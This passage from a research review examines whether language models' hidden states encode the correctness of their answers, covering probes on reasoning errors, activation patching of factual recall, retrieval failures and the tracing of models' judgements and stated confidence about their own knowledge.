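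Most of the signal appears far earlier than these peaks. The AUROC rises from 0.5 at the embedding to about 0.9 at layer 1, a gain of 0.38 to 0.41. A single layer is unlikely to be enough to check the arithmetic, so the probe at layer 1 probably relies on surface cues such as the size or format of the inserted number. The researchers compared the probe with measures of output uncertainty, which scored at most 0.694, but that comparison doesn't show how well correctness can be predicted from the text alone.

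Goel and colleagues checked whether the probe had only memorised cues specific to each error type by training it on four types and testing it on the fifth. Its AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every held-out type in every model. Cues specific to one type therefore can't explain the result, but a cue that several types share still could.

The same probe could not predict whether an inserted error would make the model's final answer wrong on a problem it otherwise solved (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). But there may have been few such failures to predict, because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems and the errors lowered this by 4 to 8 points. The probe was also trained to detect errors, and one trained to predict wrong final answers might do better. Having the model rewrite the corrupted step reduced the share of solutions the probe flagged from 96% to 100% down to 32% to 39%, but did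 not improve accuracy.

Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also probed errors supplied to the model, using wrong steps written by GPT-4o. They read the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Probes on the best heads classified steps with up to 85% accuracy, and these heads were mostly in the middle layers.

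### Two attempts at the same question

A predictor that uses only the question gives every attempt at that question the same score, so it can't rank a right attempt above a wrong one. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used this to control for question difficulty. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, is a looped transformer that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin sampled four answers to each of several hundred synthetic logic questions and averaged the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin left out answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. This exclusion matters because, in an earlier test that used everything before the line marked "final answer", 56% of the answers had already stated the right conclusion by that point.

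On the first set of questions, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. Question difficulty explained much of this advantage. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the probe scored 0.683, and a baseline that combined token probabilities with facts about the question, such as the length of the proof, scored 0.681.

In the second set, Kirin also compared right and wrong attempts at the same question. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), and the baseline did so in 52%. The question's difficulty can't explain this result because it is the same for both attempts.

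Two attempts at the same question can still reach their answers at different speeds. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the second set, the wrong attempt stated its answer first, so after 48 tokens it was usually closer to its answer. A probe that detected only how close each attempt was to its answer, and always scored the further one higher, would pick the correct attempt in 78% of pairs.

Kirin's check supports this concern. The probe ranked the right attempt higher in 76% of the 185 pairs in which the wrong answer came first, but in only 52% of the 52 pairs in which the right answer came first. Timing may not be the whole explanation, since a probe that used only timing would favour the later attempt and should fall below 50% in the second group, though 52 pairs are too few to conclude much.

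The text contains much the same information as the probe uses, since a word-count classifier on the same tokens picked the right attempt in 75% of the 73 pairs. The probe's result also did not clearly replicate: it picked the right attempt in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs in a related model, both compatible with chance.

Kirin found that the limit on solution length was another confound. On GSM8K, 60.6% of answers counted as correct when the model could write up to 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grading software could read were correct. A probe trained on labels from the 224-token limit could do well by detecting which problems need long solutions. Afzal and colleagues capped solutions at 512 tokens, and Llama's Olympiad solutions averaged 402, so some of their probe's success may also come from detecting those problems.

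The looped design also makes it possible to probe the same layer at several depths. In a separate test, Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers, where guessing would succeed 28% of the time. At layer 8, the probe succeeded 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. Probes at the last layers did no better than about 64%. If the four loops count as a single stack of 192 layers, layer 8 on the third loop is at 54% of depth. Layer 8 has the same weights on every loop, so the improvement must come from the computation that precedes it.

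### Copying states out of failed reasoning

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used activation patching instead of probes. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each GSM8K problem twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the number. Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without. The researchers then copied the hidden state of one reasoning token into the last token of the number-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every reasoning token, at every second layer and the last layer.

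In Llama, at least one copied state led to the right answer on 99.5% of problems, including all but six of the 211 where the original reasoning had failed. But each problem allowed hundreds or thousands of attempts, so a single success is an easy standard to meet. When the researchers replaced the states behind successful attempts with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of those attempts still led to the right answer.

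In Llama, the average success rate was 19.6% in the early layers, 31.4% in the middle layers and 30.0% in the late layers, with a peak at layer 17 of 32. In Qwen, it rose from 24.9% in the early layers to 27.9% in the middle and 33.8% in the late layers, with a peak at layer 28, the last.

Copying a state can lead to a right answer even if the state doesn't contain the solution. A state copied after the last layer passes through no further layers, so it can change only the next token the model writes. This worked best in Qwen, which suggests that a different first word is often enough to make the model reason despite the instruction. Llama's outputs also support this, since continuations with a full worked solution were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those with only a final number. In one example, the state of the token "jelly" after layer 1 recovered the right answer to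 a problem about jellyfish, although a single layer could hardly have solved it.

Successful copies were spread over more tokens and layers when the original reasoning was correct. Given one problem the model had solved by reasoning and one it had failed, the solved problem has the higher share of successful copies 82% of the time. Mehrafarin and colleagues infer that failed reasoning contains the relevant information only in some places. Problem difficulty could produce the same pattern, because a model that starts reasoning again is more likely to succeed on an easy problem. A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), trains probes to predict which states will work when copied, which is different from predicting whether the model's own answer is correct.

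### Whether reasoning signals lie deeper than factual ones

The clearest evidence that truth signals appear in later layers for reasoning comes from statements supplied to the model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes separate true from false factual statements almost perfectly in early to middle layers, but need much later layers for arithmetic and for counting facts in a list. The model may need to compute a result before it can represent whether the statement matches it. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that, when layers are removed, retrieval depends mostly on shallow layers and reasoning on middle and deep ones, but this concerns the ability to do the task, not a signal of success. Ghosh and colleagues found that output consistency also becomes predictable later for reasoning, though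 question wording may explain much of that difference.

Other comparisons don't show a simple shift towards the last layers. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tests a detector that chooses among supplied answers. On reasoning tasks, it scored highest with the middle third of the layers (75.6, compared with 63.7 for the early third and 69.5 for the late third). On factual tasks, it did best with all layers together. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on general exam questions, the answer DeepSeek-R1 will give, right or wrong, is readable from about layer 20 of 61 onward. On harder science questions, it is readable in the same layers but emerges more gradually during the reasoning.

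There is little evidence that models encode the correctness of their own answers at a different depth in multi-step reasoning than in factual recall. The layers that Afzal and colleagues found useful across all their mathematics problems, at 44% to 56% of depth, overlap with the 50% to 69% that Aijaz and colleagues found for facts. *ChainSearch* (2026), which uses a synthetic search task, finds that correctness can be read at many layers and token positions. Probes trained on trivia fail on mathematical word problems, which suggests that the two signals differ more clearly in direction than in depth.

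## Activation patching and the retrieval of facts

Activation patching can test whether a model uses the information in its hidden states, which probes alone don't establish. Much of the work using this method concerns how models retrieve facts. A model that gets a factual question wrong may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. This matters for correctness signals because a probe that predicts errors could be detecting either failure.

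### Patching one question

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should continue with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied prompts like this with a form of patching they call causal tracing. It runs the model three times:

- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the hidden state of every token after every layer. Suppose "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.60.
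- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can still tell that the prompt asks for a city, but not which landmark it is about. Suppose the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.10.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with the saved clean state. The later layers then run as usual. Suppose the probability rises to 0.35.

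The normalised recovery score is the share of the lost probability that the restored state brings back:

recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.35 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.5

A score of 0 means restoring the state had no effect, and 1 means it fully undid the damage. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where a clean state helps.

The score is unreliable when the corruption barely lowers the probability. If the noise lowered it only from 0.60 to 0.58, a chance fluctuation of 0.01 would change the score by 0.5. Meng and colleagues had this problem when the noise was about as large as the normal spread of token vectors, so they tripled the noise.

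### What a high score shows

A high score means that restoring the state at that place is sufficient to bring back the answer after that particular corruption, but the model may also keep the information elsewhere. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so clean states from neighbouring layers often work about as well, and the scores on the map need not add up to 1. Restoring the last token's state after the last layer always gives a score of exactly 1, wherever the model found the answer, because that state alone determines the next-token probabilities.

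Patching also detects only what differs between the two runs. The words "is in downtown" are the same in both, so restoring their states before information from the subject reaches them changes nothing, even though the model needs these words to answer with a place. A state can also score low because the model spreads the information over several states, none of which is enough alone.

### Where the subject's facts come in

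Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, using ten samples of noise for each fact. The right word had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones. Restoring clean states raised the probability in two regions, the last token of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, and the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The best of these middle layers was layer 15 (counting from 0), a third of the way up the model. Restoring the state there recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost, for a recovery score of 0.47.

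The paper's appendix lists the restored probability at this layer as 15.0%, which would lower the score to 0.35. It lists the same 15.0% for a separate test of the feed-forward blocks, so one of the two figures may be an error. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact raises the average restored probability to 19.5%, or a score of 0.60. This average is biased upward, just as a probe's accuracy is when its best layer is chosen using the test data.

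Restoring only what the feed-forward blocks had added at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention blocks. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, around layer 32. Restoring a single block had almost no effect, so each test restored blocks in ten consecutive layers. The tests therefore locate the feed-forward contribution only to within about a fifth of the network.

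Another test restored a clean state at the subject token but held the feed-forward blocks there to their corrupted outputs. Restoring a state from the lowest layers then no longer helped the model recover the correct answer, while restoring one from a higher layer still did. This suggests that the model needs the middle feed-forward blocks to turn the subject's name into facts about it, and that by the higher layers the state already contains those facts. Meng and colleagues propose that attention then copies the result to the last token.

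Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) described that later part of the process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. In their account, the model first adds information about the subject to the subject's last token. For "Space Needle", that might include its city, its height and the fact that it is a tower. Information about the relation, here "is in downtown", reaches the last token of the prompt, followed by information about the subject. Attention heads at the last token then extract the attribute that completes the prompt.

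### What has come into question

Meng and colleagues also supported their account with an editing method, ROME, which changes the weights of one middle feed-forward block so that the model gives a new answer, such as Paris for the location of the Space Needle. ROME succeeded on 99.8% of edits in a standard test, but ordinary fine-tuning of layer 1 alone succeeded on 99.6%. Being able to change an answer by editing a layer is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the fact there. Hase and colleagues made this objection directly in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which found that causal tracing was a poor guide to which layers were best to edit. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, still treat it as an open question whether methods based on internal states reliably show that a model has stored a fact.

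Restoring the subject's last token doesn't always recover the answer. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, restoring "Mitsubishi" recovers it, but restoring "Electric" does not. The best layer to restore also differs between models. For work on correctness, the main limitation is that GPT-2 XL already got all 1,000 facts right, so the map describes successful recall and doesn't show which step fails when the model gives a wrong answer.

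### When the answer reaches the last token

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, patched the last token of the prompt instead of the subject. They asked each question in a standard wording and in variants that changed the phrasing, format, context or language. While the model processed a variant, they replaced the last token's state at one layer with the state from the standard wording. As a control, they used a state from a different question about the same relation, such as one about another person's native language. The table gives the share of cases in which the model then answered correctly.

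| Depth of the patch | State from the same question | State from a different question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 50–75% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Final quarter | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

At 40% to 50% of depth, the success rate hardly depends on which question the copied state comes from. This is probably because the last token does not yet contain the answer and later layers can still bring it in from the subject's tokens, which the patch leaves unchanged. In the final quarter, few layers remain to do this, so the model mostly gives whatever answer the copied state contains. Between the first and last rows, the success rate therefore rises by 0.49 when the state comes from the same question and supplies the right answer, and falls by 0.29 when it comes from a different question and overwrites that answer.

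The result in the final quarter is therefore almost guaranteed in any transformer. The middle row is more informative because it shows that answer-specific information is already reaching the last token between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers.

These late effects are consistent with Meng and colleagues' peak at a third of the depth, because the two studies patched different tokens. The model can retrieve facts about the Space Needle at the subject's last token a third of the way through its layers, then move "Seattle" to the end of the prompt many layers later. Meng and colleagues also found late effects at the prompt's last token.

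Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, patched a prompt ending in "the atomic number of element", where the last token also stood for the subject. They used the other elements' states to calculate that token's state for a given element, then inserted the result. In Llama-3.1-70B, this began to work at layer 20 of 80. With the best spatial arrangements of the elements, over 70% of the predicted atomic numbers were within 2 of the right one. A patch at the last token can therefore work in an early layer if that token also represents the subject.

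They also found that middle layers contain more than the requested answer. When a prompt asked for an element's atomic number, a probe at the last token could predict the element's group in the periodic table about as well as when the prompt asked for the group. In the late layers, the probe's predictions were much less accurate. The probe might have inferred the group from the element's identity, but the decline still suggests that late layers mainly keep the information needed for the answer.

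### The layer at which an answer takes hold

Rana measured more precisely at which layer the answer becomes available at the last token. For each answer, such as "Argentina", Rana averaged the states of all the questions that a model had answered that way. A question counted as readable at a layer if its state was closer to the average for the model's own answer than to the average for any other answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of readable questions jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. This jump came at 47% of the model's depth, compared with 62% in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-1B and 71% in Qwen2.5-7B. The jump was much smaller for questions about sports than for those whose answers were countries, cities or languages.

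Rana tried to correct wrong answers by shifting the state. This almost always failed before the jump but usually worked late in the network. Each shift was the difference between the average state for the right answer and the average state for the answer given. At 90% of the network's depth, these shifts corrected 83% to 97% of wrong answers, while random shifts of the same size corrected 2% to 4%. The later shifts are much larger, but size doesn't explain the difference in success. In Llama-3.2-1B, a shift equal to 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of errors at the layer of the jump and at most 2% before it.

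Rana suggests that early shifts fail because the answer arrives later and overwrites them. Rana did not test this, but it would also explain Shi and colleagues' control at 40% to 50% of depth, where a state from the wrong question does no more harm than one from the right question.

The jump marks the depth at which an answer, right or wrong, becomes available. The averages are built from the answers the model gives, so a wrong "Chile" becomes readable in the same way as a right one. A correctness probe that starts to work around this depth may do so only because it can now use the answer as a clue.

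### A patch that supplies no fact

Patching can also restore a right answer without supplying any information about it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, on invented capitals written as "The capital of X is Y." The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly for 99.5% of the facts, but got none right when the prompt was the list item "- Capital of X:". A second model had earlier been trained on other facts in five different wordings. After identical training on the new capitals, it answered the list prompt correctly 97.7% of the time, although its training had not included that wording either. The first model had evidently stored the capitals but could not retrieve them with the list prompt.

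The researchers then patched the first model by inserting a state from a prompt that ended in "is" at the last token of the list prompt. The table shows the share of correct answers after patching at two depths.

| Source of the inserted state | After 4 layers (17%) | After 6 layers (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same country's capital | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Different country's capital | 95.1% | 70.1% |
| A country's currency | 94.6% | 75.7% |
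| "The weather today is" | 73.4% | 1.8% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 0% |

A state from a different country works almost as well as one from the same country, and the model still gives the capital of the country in its own prompt, so the inserted state can't be the source of the fact. It seems to make the model retrieve the fact in a way that suits a sentence ending in "is". At the earliest depth, the patch amounts to replacing the colon with "is", and making that change in the list prompt itself gives 94.8% with no patch. After six layers, a state from the weather sentence no longer works, so the state also has to come from a prompt about a country, though it needn't be the same country.

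Jang and colleagues found that patching the country's own token restored nothing at any of the seven depths they tried. The contrast with Meng and colleagues' result follows from the design. Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject, so patching in a clean subject state could repair the damage. Jang and colleagues' two prompts name the same country but differ in how they ask for its capital.

All their patches were in the first quarter of the network. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that in deeper layers, a state from a different country would start to bring in the wrong capital. The finding also comes from small models and invented facts, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B the list prompt already worked 60% of the time without any patch. Still, the finding weakens the common inference that a patch which restores the right answer must have contained it. The same doubt applies to states copied out of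 failed chains of thought, since some of them may only prompt the model to start reasoning again.

The patches can be compared by the token they change and what they supply:

| Study | Token changed | What the new state supplies | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Last token of the subject | The identity of the subject, and facts about it | Peak at 33% of depth |
| Lei and Cooper | Last token, which is also the subject | The identity of the subject | From 25% |
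| Jang and colleagues | Last token | A mode of retrieval | 0–25% (nothing deeper tested) |
| Rana | Last token | The right answer | From 47–71%, best at 90% |
| Shi and colleagues | Last token | The right answer | From 50%, best in the final quarter |

### How often a wrong answer hides a stored fact

Jang and colleagues created their retrieval failures through training. Calderon and colleagues looked for them in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, using only the models' answers. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model, given the original passage, could usually complete the sentence or answer a question that followed the passage. It counted as known only if the model usually answered four questions correctly without the passage. Two of these questions reversed the direction of the fact, for example from "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" to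 "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as "stored" if the model passes one of two tests, but as "known" only if it passes four of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would count as having stored 99% of the facts and as knowing 66%. Results for questions about the same fact are correlated, so the definitions distort the gap less than this example suggests, but its size is still not an exact measure of failed recall.

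The effect of reasoning is better evidence that the models had stored the facts. In models trained to reason, thinking before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. The questions need no chain of deductions, so reasoning probably helped the models retrieve facts they had already stored. Results for rare facts also suggest a problem with recall more than storage. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

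### Recovering a word from its first letter

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, used hints to test whether models store words they fail to produce. They gave six Qwen and Llama models definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words, and counted a word as a failure only if the model never produced it in 21 attempts. They then retried the failed words with a hint, which was the first letter in English or the first character in Chinese. Because the models would have produced some of these words on further attempts anyway, they also ran a matched retry without the hint.

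In English, the models produced the correct word in 11.2% of retries without a hint and 61.6% when given its first letter. A wrong first letter lowered the rate to 4.8%, so the benefit did not come merely from an extra instruction. In Chinese, the correct first letter raised the rate from 4.5% to 34.3%. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B was given a definition of "unilateralism" and answered "isolationism" 21 times. When told that the word began with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 samples.

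The hint could help the model retrieve a word it had linked to the definition, or the model could use it to search for any word that fits both the definition and the letter. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations. When they gave the first letter of a wrong word that fitted the definition about as well, the models produced that word 33% of the time, compared with 62% for the right word. This gap favours retrieval, but it rests on only 44 definitions and disappears in Chinese.

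The result also may not extend to facts. On a set of capitals, chemical elements and two-digit multiplications, the right first unit recovered only 2.0% of the answers that the models had failed to produce but could pick out of four options, about the same as a wrong first unit. This may be partly because the multiplications have no stored word to retrieve. The evidence from Calderon and colleagues is more relevant to facts.

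### Signals that predict a failure to name

Xia and colleagues also tested which signals predict that a model will fail to name a word. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two languages. The last two rows instead show how well failures can be predicted without using the model.

| Signal | When it is available | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Variation among 20 sampled answers | After sampling | 0.73–0.81 |
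| Probability the model gives to its answer being correct | After the answer | 0.72–0.84 |
| Probe on hidden states | Before the answer | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if it would recognise the word | Before the answer | 0.52–0.70 |
| Confidence stated as a number | Before the answer | 0.50–0.59 |
| Word frequency, length and similar features | Without the model | 0.60–0.61 English, 0.73–0.75 Chinese |
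| How often the five other models fail on the word | Without the model | 0.86–0.93 |

The internal signals predict a model's failures better than its stated confidence does, and two of them are available before the model writes anything. But other models' failures predict a model's failures much better than its own hidden states do. In Chinese, even simple features of the word do so better than the probe. Xia and colleagues conclude that the probe mostly detects how hard the word is for any model. They recommend the probe as a warning signal but do not treat it as evidence that the model represents its own state.

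The probe worked best between layers 22 and 30 in models with 28 or 32 layers, and between layers 76 and 80 in models with 80. These layers are deeper than the 50% to 69% of model depth at which Aijaz and colleagues' probes best separated known from unknown facts. Xia and colleagues connect these late peaks to models selecting a word late, but they report only the best layers, so the scores may have been nearly as high much earlier.

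None of these signals reliably distinguished failures on words a model could still recognise from failures on words it could not. The probe did better than chance in only one of eight combinations of model and language. Each model had only 18 to 41 unrecognised English words, and the labels are imperfect. When given the first letter, the models produced 49% of the unrecognised English words, compared with 63% of the recognised ones, so many of the "unrecognised" words were evidently present in the model.

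Rana had more success with a related distinction between two kinds of wrong answers to factual questions. In near misses, the model picked the right option in multiple choice, and in gaps it did not. At the layer where answers become readable, the state in a near miss was usually closer to the average for the right answer. Ranking the candidate answers by this distance separated near misses from gaps with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82, while the model's confidence in its reply scored only 0.49 to 0.66. Ranking by the final output probabilities worked about as well as ranking by distance, at 0.77 to 0.82. Both rankings require knowing the right answer, so they can help explain an error but can't detect one.

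## Activation patching of the model's judgement about its own answer

Researchers have also used activation patching to trace a model's judgement of itself, such as a "yes" when asked whether it can answer a question. They measure whether restoring a hidden state brings back that reply, even if the reply is wrong. The experiments therefore show which states the judgement depends on, but those states may not reliably predict whether the model's answer is correct.

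### Tracing the reply to "Can you answer this?"

Fu and colleagues applied the causal tracing method of Meng and colleagues to the yes/no judgement behind their score J. They call this judgement the model's "feeling of knowing", after the psychological term for a person's sense of whether they know an answer. They use the phrase only for the model's behaviour. The model first judges whether it can answer a factual question. They then corrupt the question's subject and restore internal states to see which ones bring the original judgement back.

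In Qwen2.5-7B, recovery is strongest about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and the pattern is similar in the other Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues contrast this with factual recall, which Meng and colleagues traced to about a third of the way through GPT-2 XL. Fu and colleagues infer that the model judges its own knowledge, and that this judgement is separate from recalling the fact.

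The wording of the prompt has little effect on where recovery peaks. Fu and colleagues traced the same 40 questions in Qwen2.5-7B with six versions of the prompt, including ones that asked for "1" or "2", "A" or "B", and "can" or "cannot" instead of "yes" or "no". Recovery peaked at layer 20 or 21 of 28 (71% or 75% of depth) with every version, and strong recovery occurred only between layers 16 and 23.

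The layers where patching has the most effect depend on which tokens are patched. Restoring the activations at the question tokens recovered the model's judgement mainly in the early and middle layers. Restoring them at the suffix, the few tokens between the question and the model's reply, recovered it mainly in the last third of the layers. This split appeared at all six model sizes, in cases where the model correctly judged that it could answer.

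One would expect the effect of patching to peak in the intermediate layers at tokens that pass information along. If the researchers restore such a token at too early a layer, later layers can bring in the corrupted subject again, and if they restore it too late, the tokens after it have already attended to the corrupted version. Only the last token of the prompt avoids the second problem, because no prompt tokens follow it.

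Fu and colleagues also looked at ten questions in Qwen2.5-14B, grouped by whether the model's answer was right and whether it had judged that it could answer. In all four groups, the suffix mattered mainly after about 60% of the model's depth. They conclude that the late signal does not simply track correctness. Ten questions is a very small sample, and the model answered only one of them correctly after judging that it could not. But the result is unsurprising, because the patch restores whichever judgement the model originally made.

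### Other explanations for the late peak

Fu and colleagues compare the judgement with factual recall using peaks at different tokens. The early peak for facts is at the last token of the subject, while the late peak for the judgement is at the end of the prompt, where facts also have a late effect. Since both kinds of tracing show an early effect in the question and a late one just before the reply, comparing the early effect for facts with the late effect for judgements can't show that the judgement happens later.

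The comparison also involves different models, but this matters less. The difference in depth isn't just a difference between GPT-2 and Qwen, because Qwen2.5 models also have an early site for facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced facts in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts that each model could complete. As in GPT-2, restoring the subject's last token in the early layers helped recover the facts. The attention blocks there seemed to contribute more than in GPT-2, though the evidence is mixed. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, holding a feed-forward block to its corrupted output removed 84% of the recovery, while doing the same to an attention block removed only 8%. Choe and colleagues tested each block at the layer where that kind of block had the most concentrated effect. However,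 setting the outputs of several consecutive attention blocks to zero did make the model's predictions worse.

The late peak may also come from the output format, because a model has to select a one-word reply near the end of its layers, whatever the reply is about. Results from the smallest models support this explanation. In the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, J predicts correctness barely better than chance, yet the suffix has the same late effect. The late layers of these models evidently produce a "yes" that is almost unrelated to whether the model can answer.

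The six versions of the prompt don't rule this out, because they all ask for a choice between two short replies. A better control would be a yes/no question unrelated to the model's knowledge, such as whether the original question names a person. If the effect of patching on that reply also peaked around layer 20, the depth would have little to do with self-assessment. Fu and colleagues caution that the locations depend on the prompt, the token positions and the intervention, and don't establish a single place where the model makes the judgement.

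### Training the facts and training the judgement

Fu and colleagues' second line of evidence comes from fine-tuning (training an existing model further). They fine-tuned seven models (the six Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B) on answers to trivia questions, on the yes/no judgement, or on the answers and then the judgement. They tested each version on questions outside the training set. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B, the model whose judgement worsened most from training on answers.

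| Training | Accuracy | AUROC of J | Says it can answer, but is wrong | Says it can't, but would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0.739 | 8% of wrong answers | 68% of right answers |
| Answers | 51% | 0.519 | 18% | 86% |
| Judgement | 42% | 0.777 | 19% | 39% |
| Answers, then judgement | 50% | 0.790 | 28% | 27% |

Out of 100 questions, the model gets 39 right before training. It says "yes" to about 12 of those (32%) and to about 5 of the 61 it gets wrong (8%). Of these roughly 17 "yes" replies, 72% go with a right answer. After training on answers, the model gets 51 right, and it says "yes" to about 7 of those and about 9 of the 49 it gets wrong. It still says "yes" about as often, but only 45% of those replies go with a right answer, slightly below its overall accuracy of 51%.

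Fu and colleagues describe this as the judgement failing to keep up with new knowledge, but the training seems to have been more disruptive than that. If the judgements had stayed the same while some wrong answers became right, a larger share of the "yes" replies would have accompanied right answers. That share fell, so either the training changed the judgements themselves or the model lost many right answers it previously had. The 12-point gain in accuracy may come from learning to answer in a better form rather than from new knowledge, because the training didn't include the test questions.

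Training on answers raised accuracy in all seven models, by 2 to 12 points, and lowered J's AUROC in six. Outside Qwen2.5-3B, the declines were only 0.016 to 0.042. If these tests used about 1,000 questions, as most of the paper's other tests did, each AUROC would have a standard error of just under 0.02. The size of the decline also depends on the training settings. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.519 in the main run, but only to an average of 0.627 in three reruns with a larger batch size. Editing 200 facts directly, without ordinary training, lowered the AUROC by 0.017 on other questions.

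Training the judgement raised the AUROC in all seven models and changed accuracy by at most 3 points in six of them. In the smallest model, accuracy dropped from 20% to 6%. Training can therefore improve a model's replies about its knowledge with little change in its answers. The method failed in two other, older models, Llama-2 7B and 13B, where the AUROC stayed at 0.50.

The researchers also compared how much each layer's weights changed in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on answers mostly changed the early and middle layers, while training the judgement mostly changed the deep ones. They take this as support for the tracing result, but the comparison has the same weakness, because teaching a model to choose between two reply words might well change its late layers whatever the question is.

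### Cues that change the judgement

Better evidence that the judgement differs from recall comes from experiments that change one much more than the other. Fu and colleagues placed short texts before 1,460 trivia questions, leaving out any text that contained the answer. They used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to judge itself.

| Text before the question | Mean J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
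| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Related but false sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

Replacing unrelated words with related ones raises J by 0.49 but accuracy by only about 5 points. False sentences on the right topic raise J even further, while accuracy falls slightly. The judgement seems to respond to how much relevant material is available. This resembles the psychologist Asher Koriat's theory of the feeling of knowing, in which people infer that they know something from how much comes to mind, whether or not it is correct.

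J also rises when the model's answers are more consistent. Among 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts, Fu and colleagues found a mean J of 0.41 when the wrong answers were scattered and 0.81 when they were nearly all the same. The model had special training, and without the same tests on the original model, these results don't show whether that training created this sensitivity to consistency.

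The judgement is more accurate when the prompt includes the model's own reasoning. On 440 competition mathematics problems, the trained judgement had an AUROC of 0.60 with the question alone and 0.91 with the full reasoning. In the second case, the model is assessing an answer it has already given rather than predicting whether it can answer.

### Restoring stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced this kind of assessment in Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model. The prompt shows the model a trivia question and the answer it gave earlier, then asks it to rate that answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The experiment focuses on two tokens:

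- PANL, the "post-answer newline", is the line break immediately after the answer.
- CC, the "confidence colon", is the colon at the very end of the prompt, after which the model gives its rating.

More than a hundred tokens of instructions separate the two. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the state at the newline can contain information from the question and the answer but not from the instructions that follow.

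The researchers took 200 answers that the model had rated highly. They replaced the answer tokens' vectors with averages from other trials, leaving the question intact. The model's rating dropped to the lowest class. They then restored the clean state of one token at one layer and measured how much of the lost confidence came back, using the same recovery score as for facts.

Restoring the activation at the newline worked best at layer 25 (40% of depth), where it recovered 24% of the confidence. Restoring the activation at the colon had little effect until about layer 30 (48% of depth), then recovered nearly all of the confidence in the later layers. The newline therefore takes effect at earlier layers than the colon. Restoring the activation at the token just after the newline had no effect.

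The colon's recovery in late layers is guaranteed, as it is for the last token of any prompt. A peak at the newline is more informative because the model doesn't reply there, so the output format can't explain it. But restoring a single state recovers only a quarter of the confidence.

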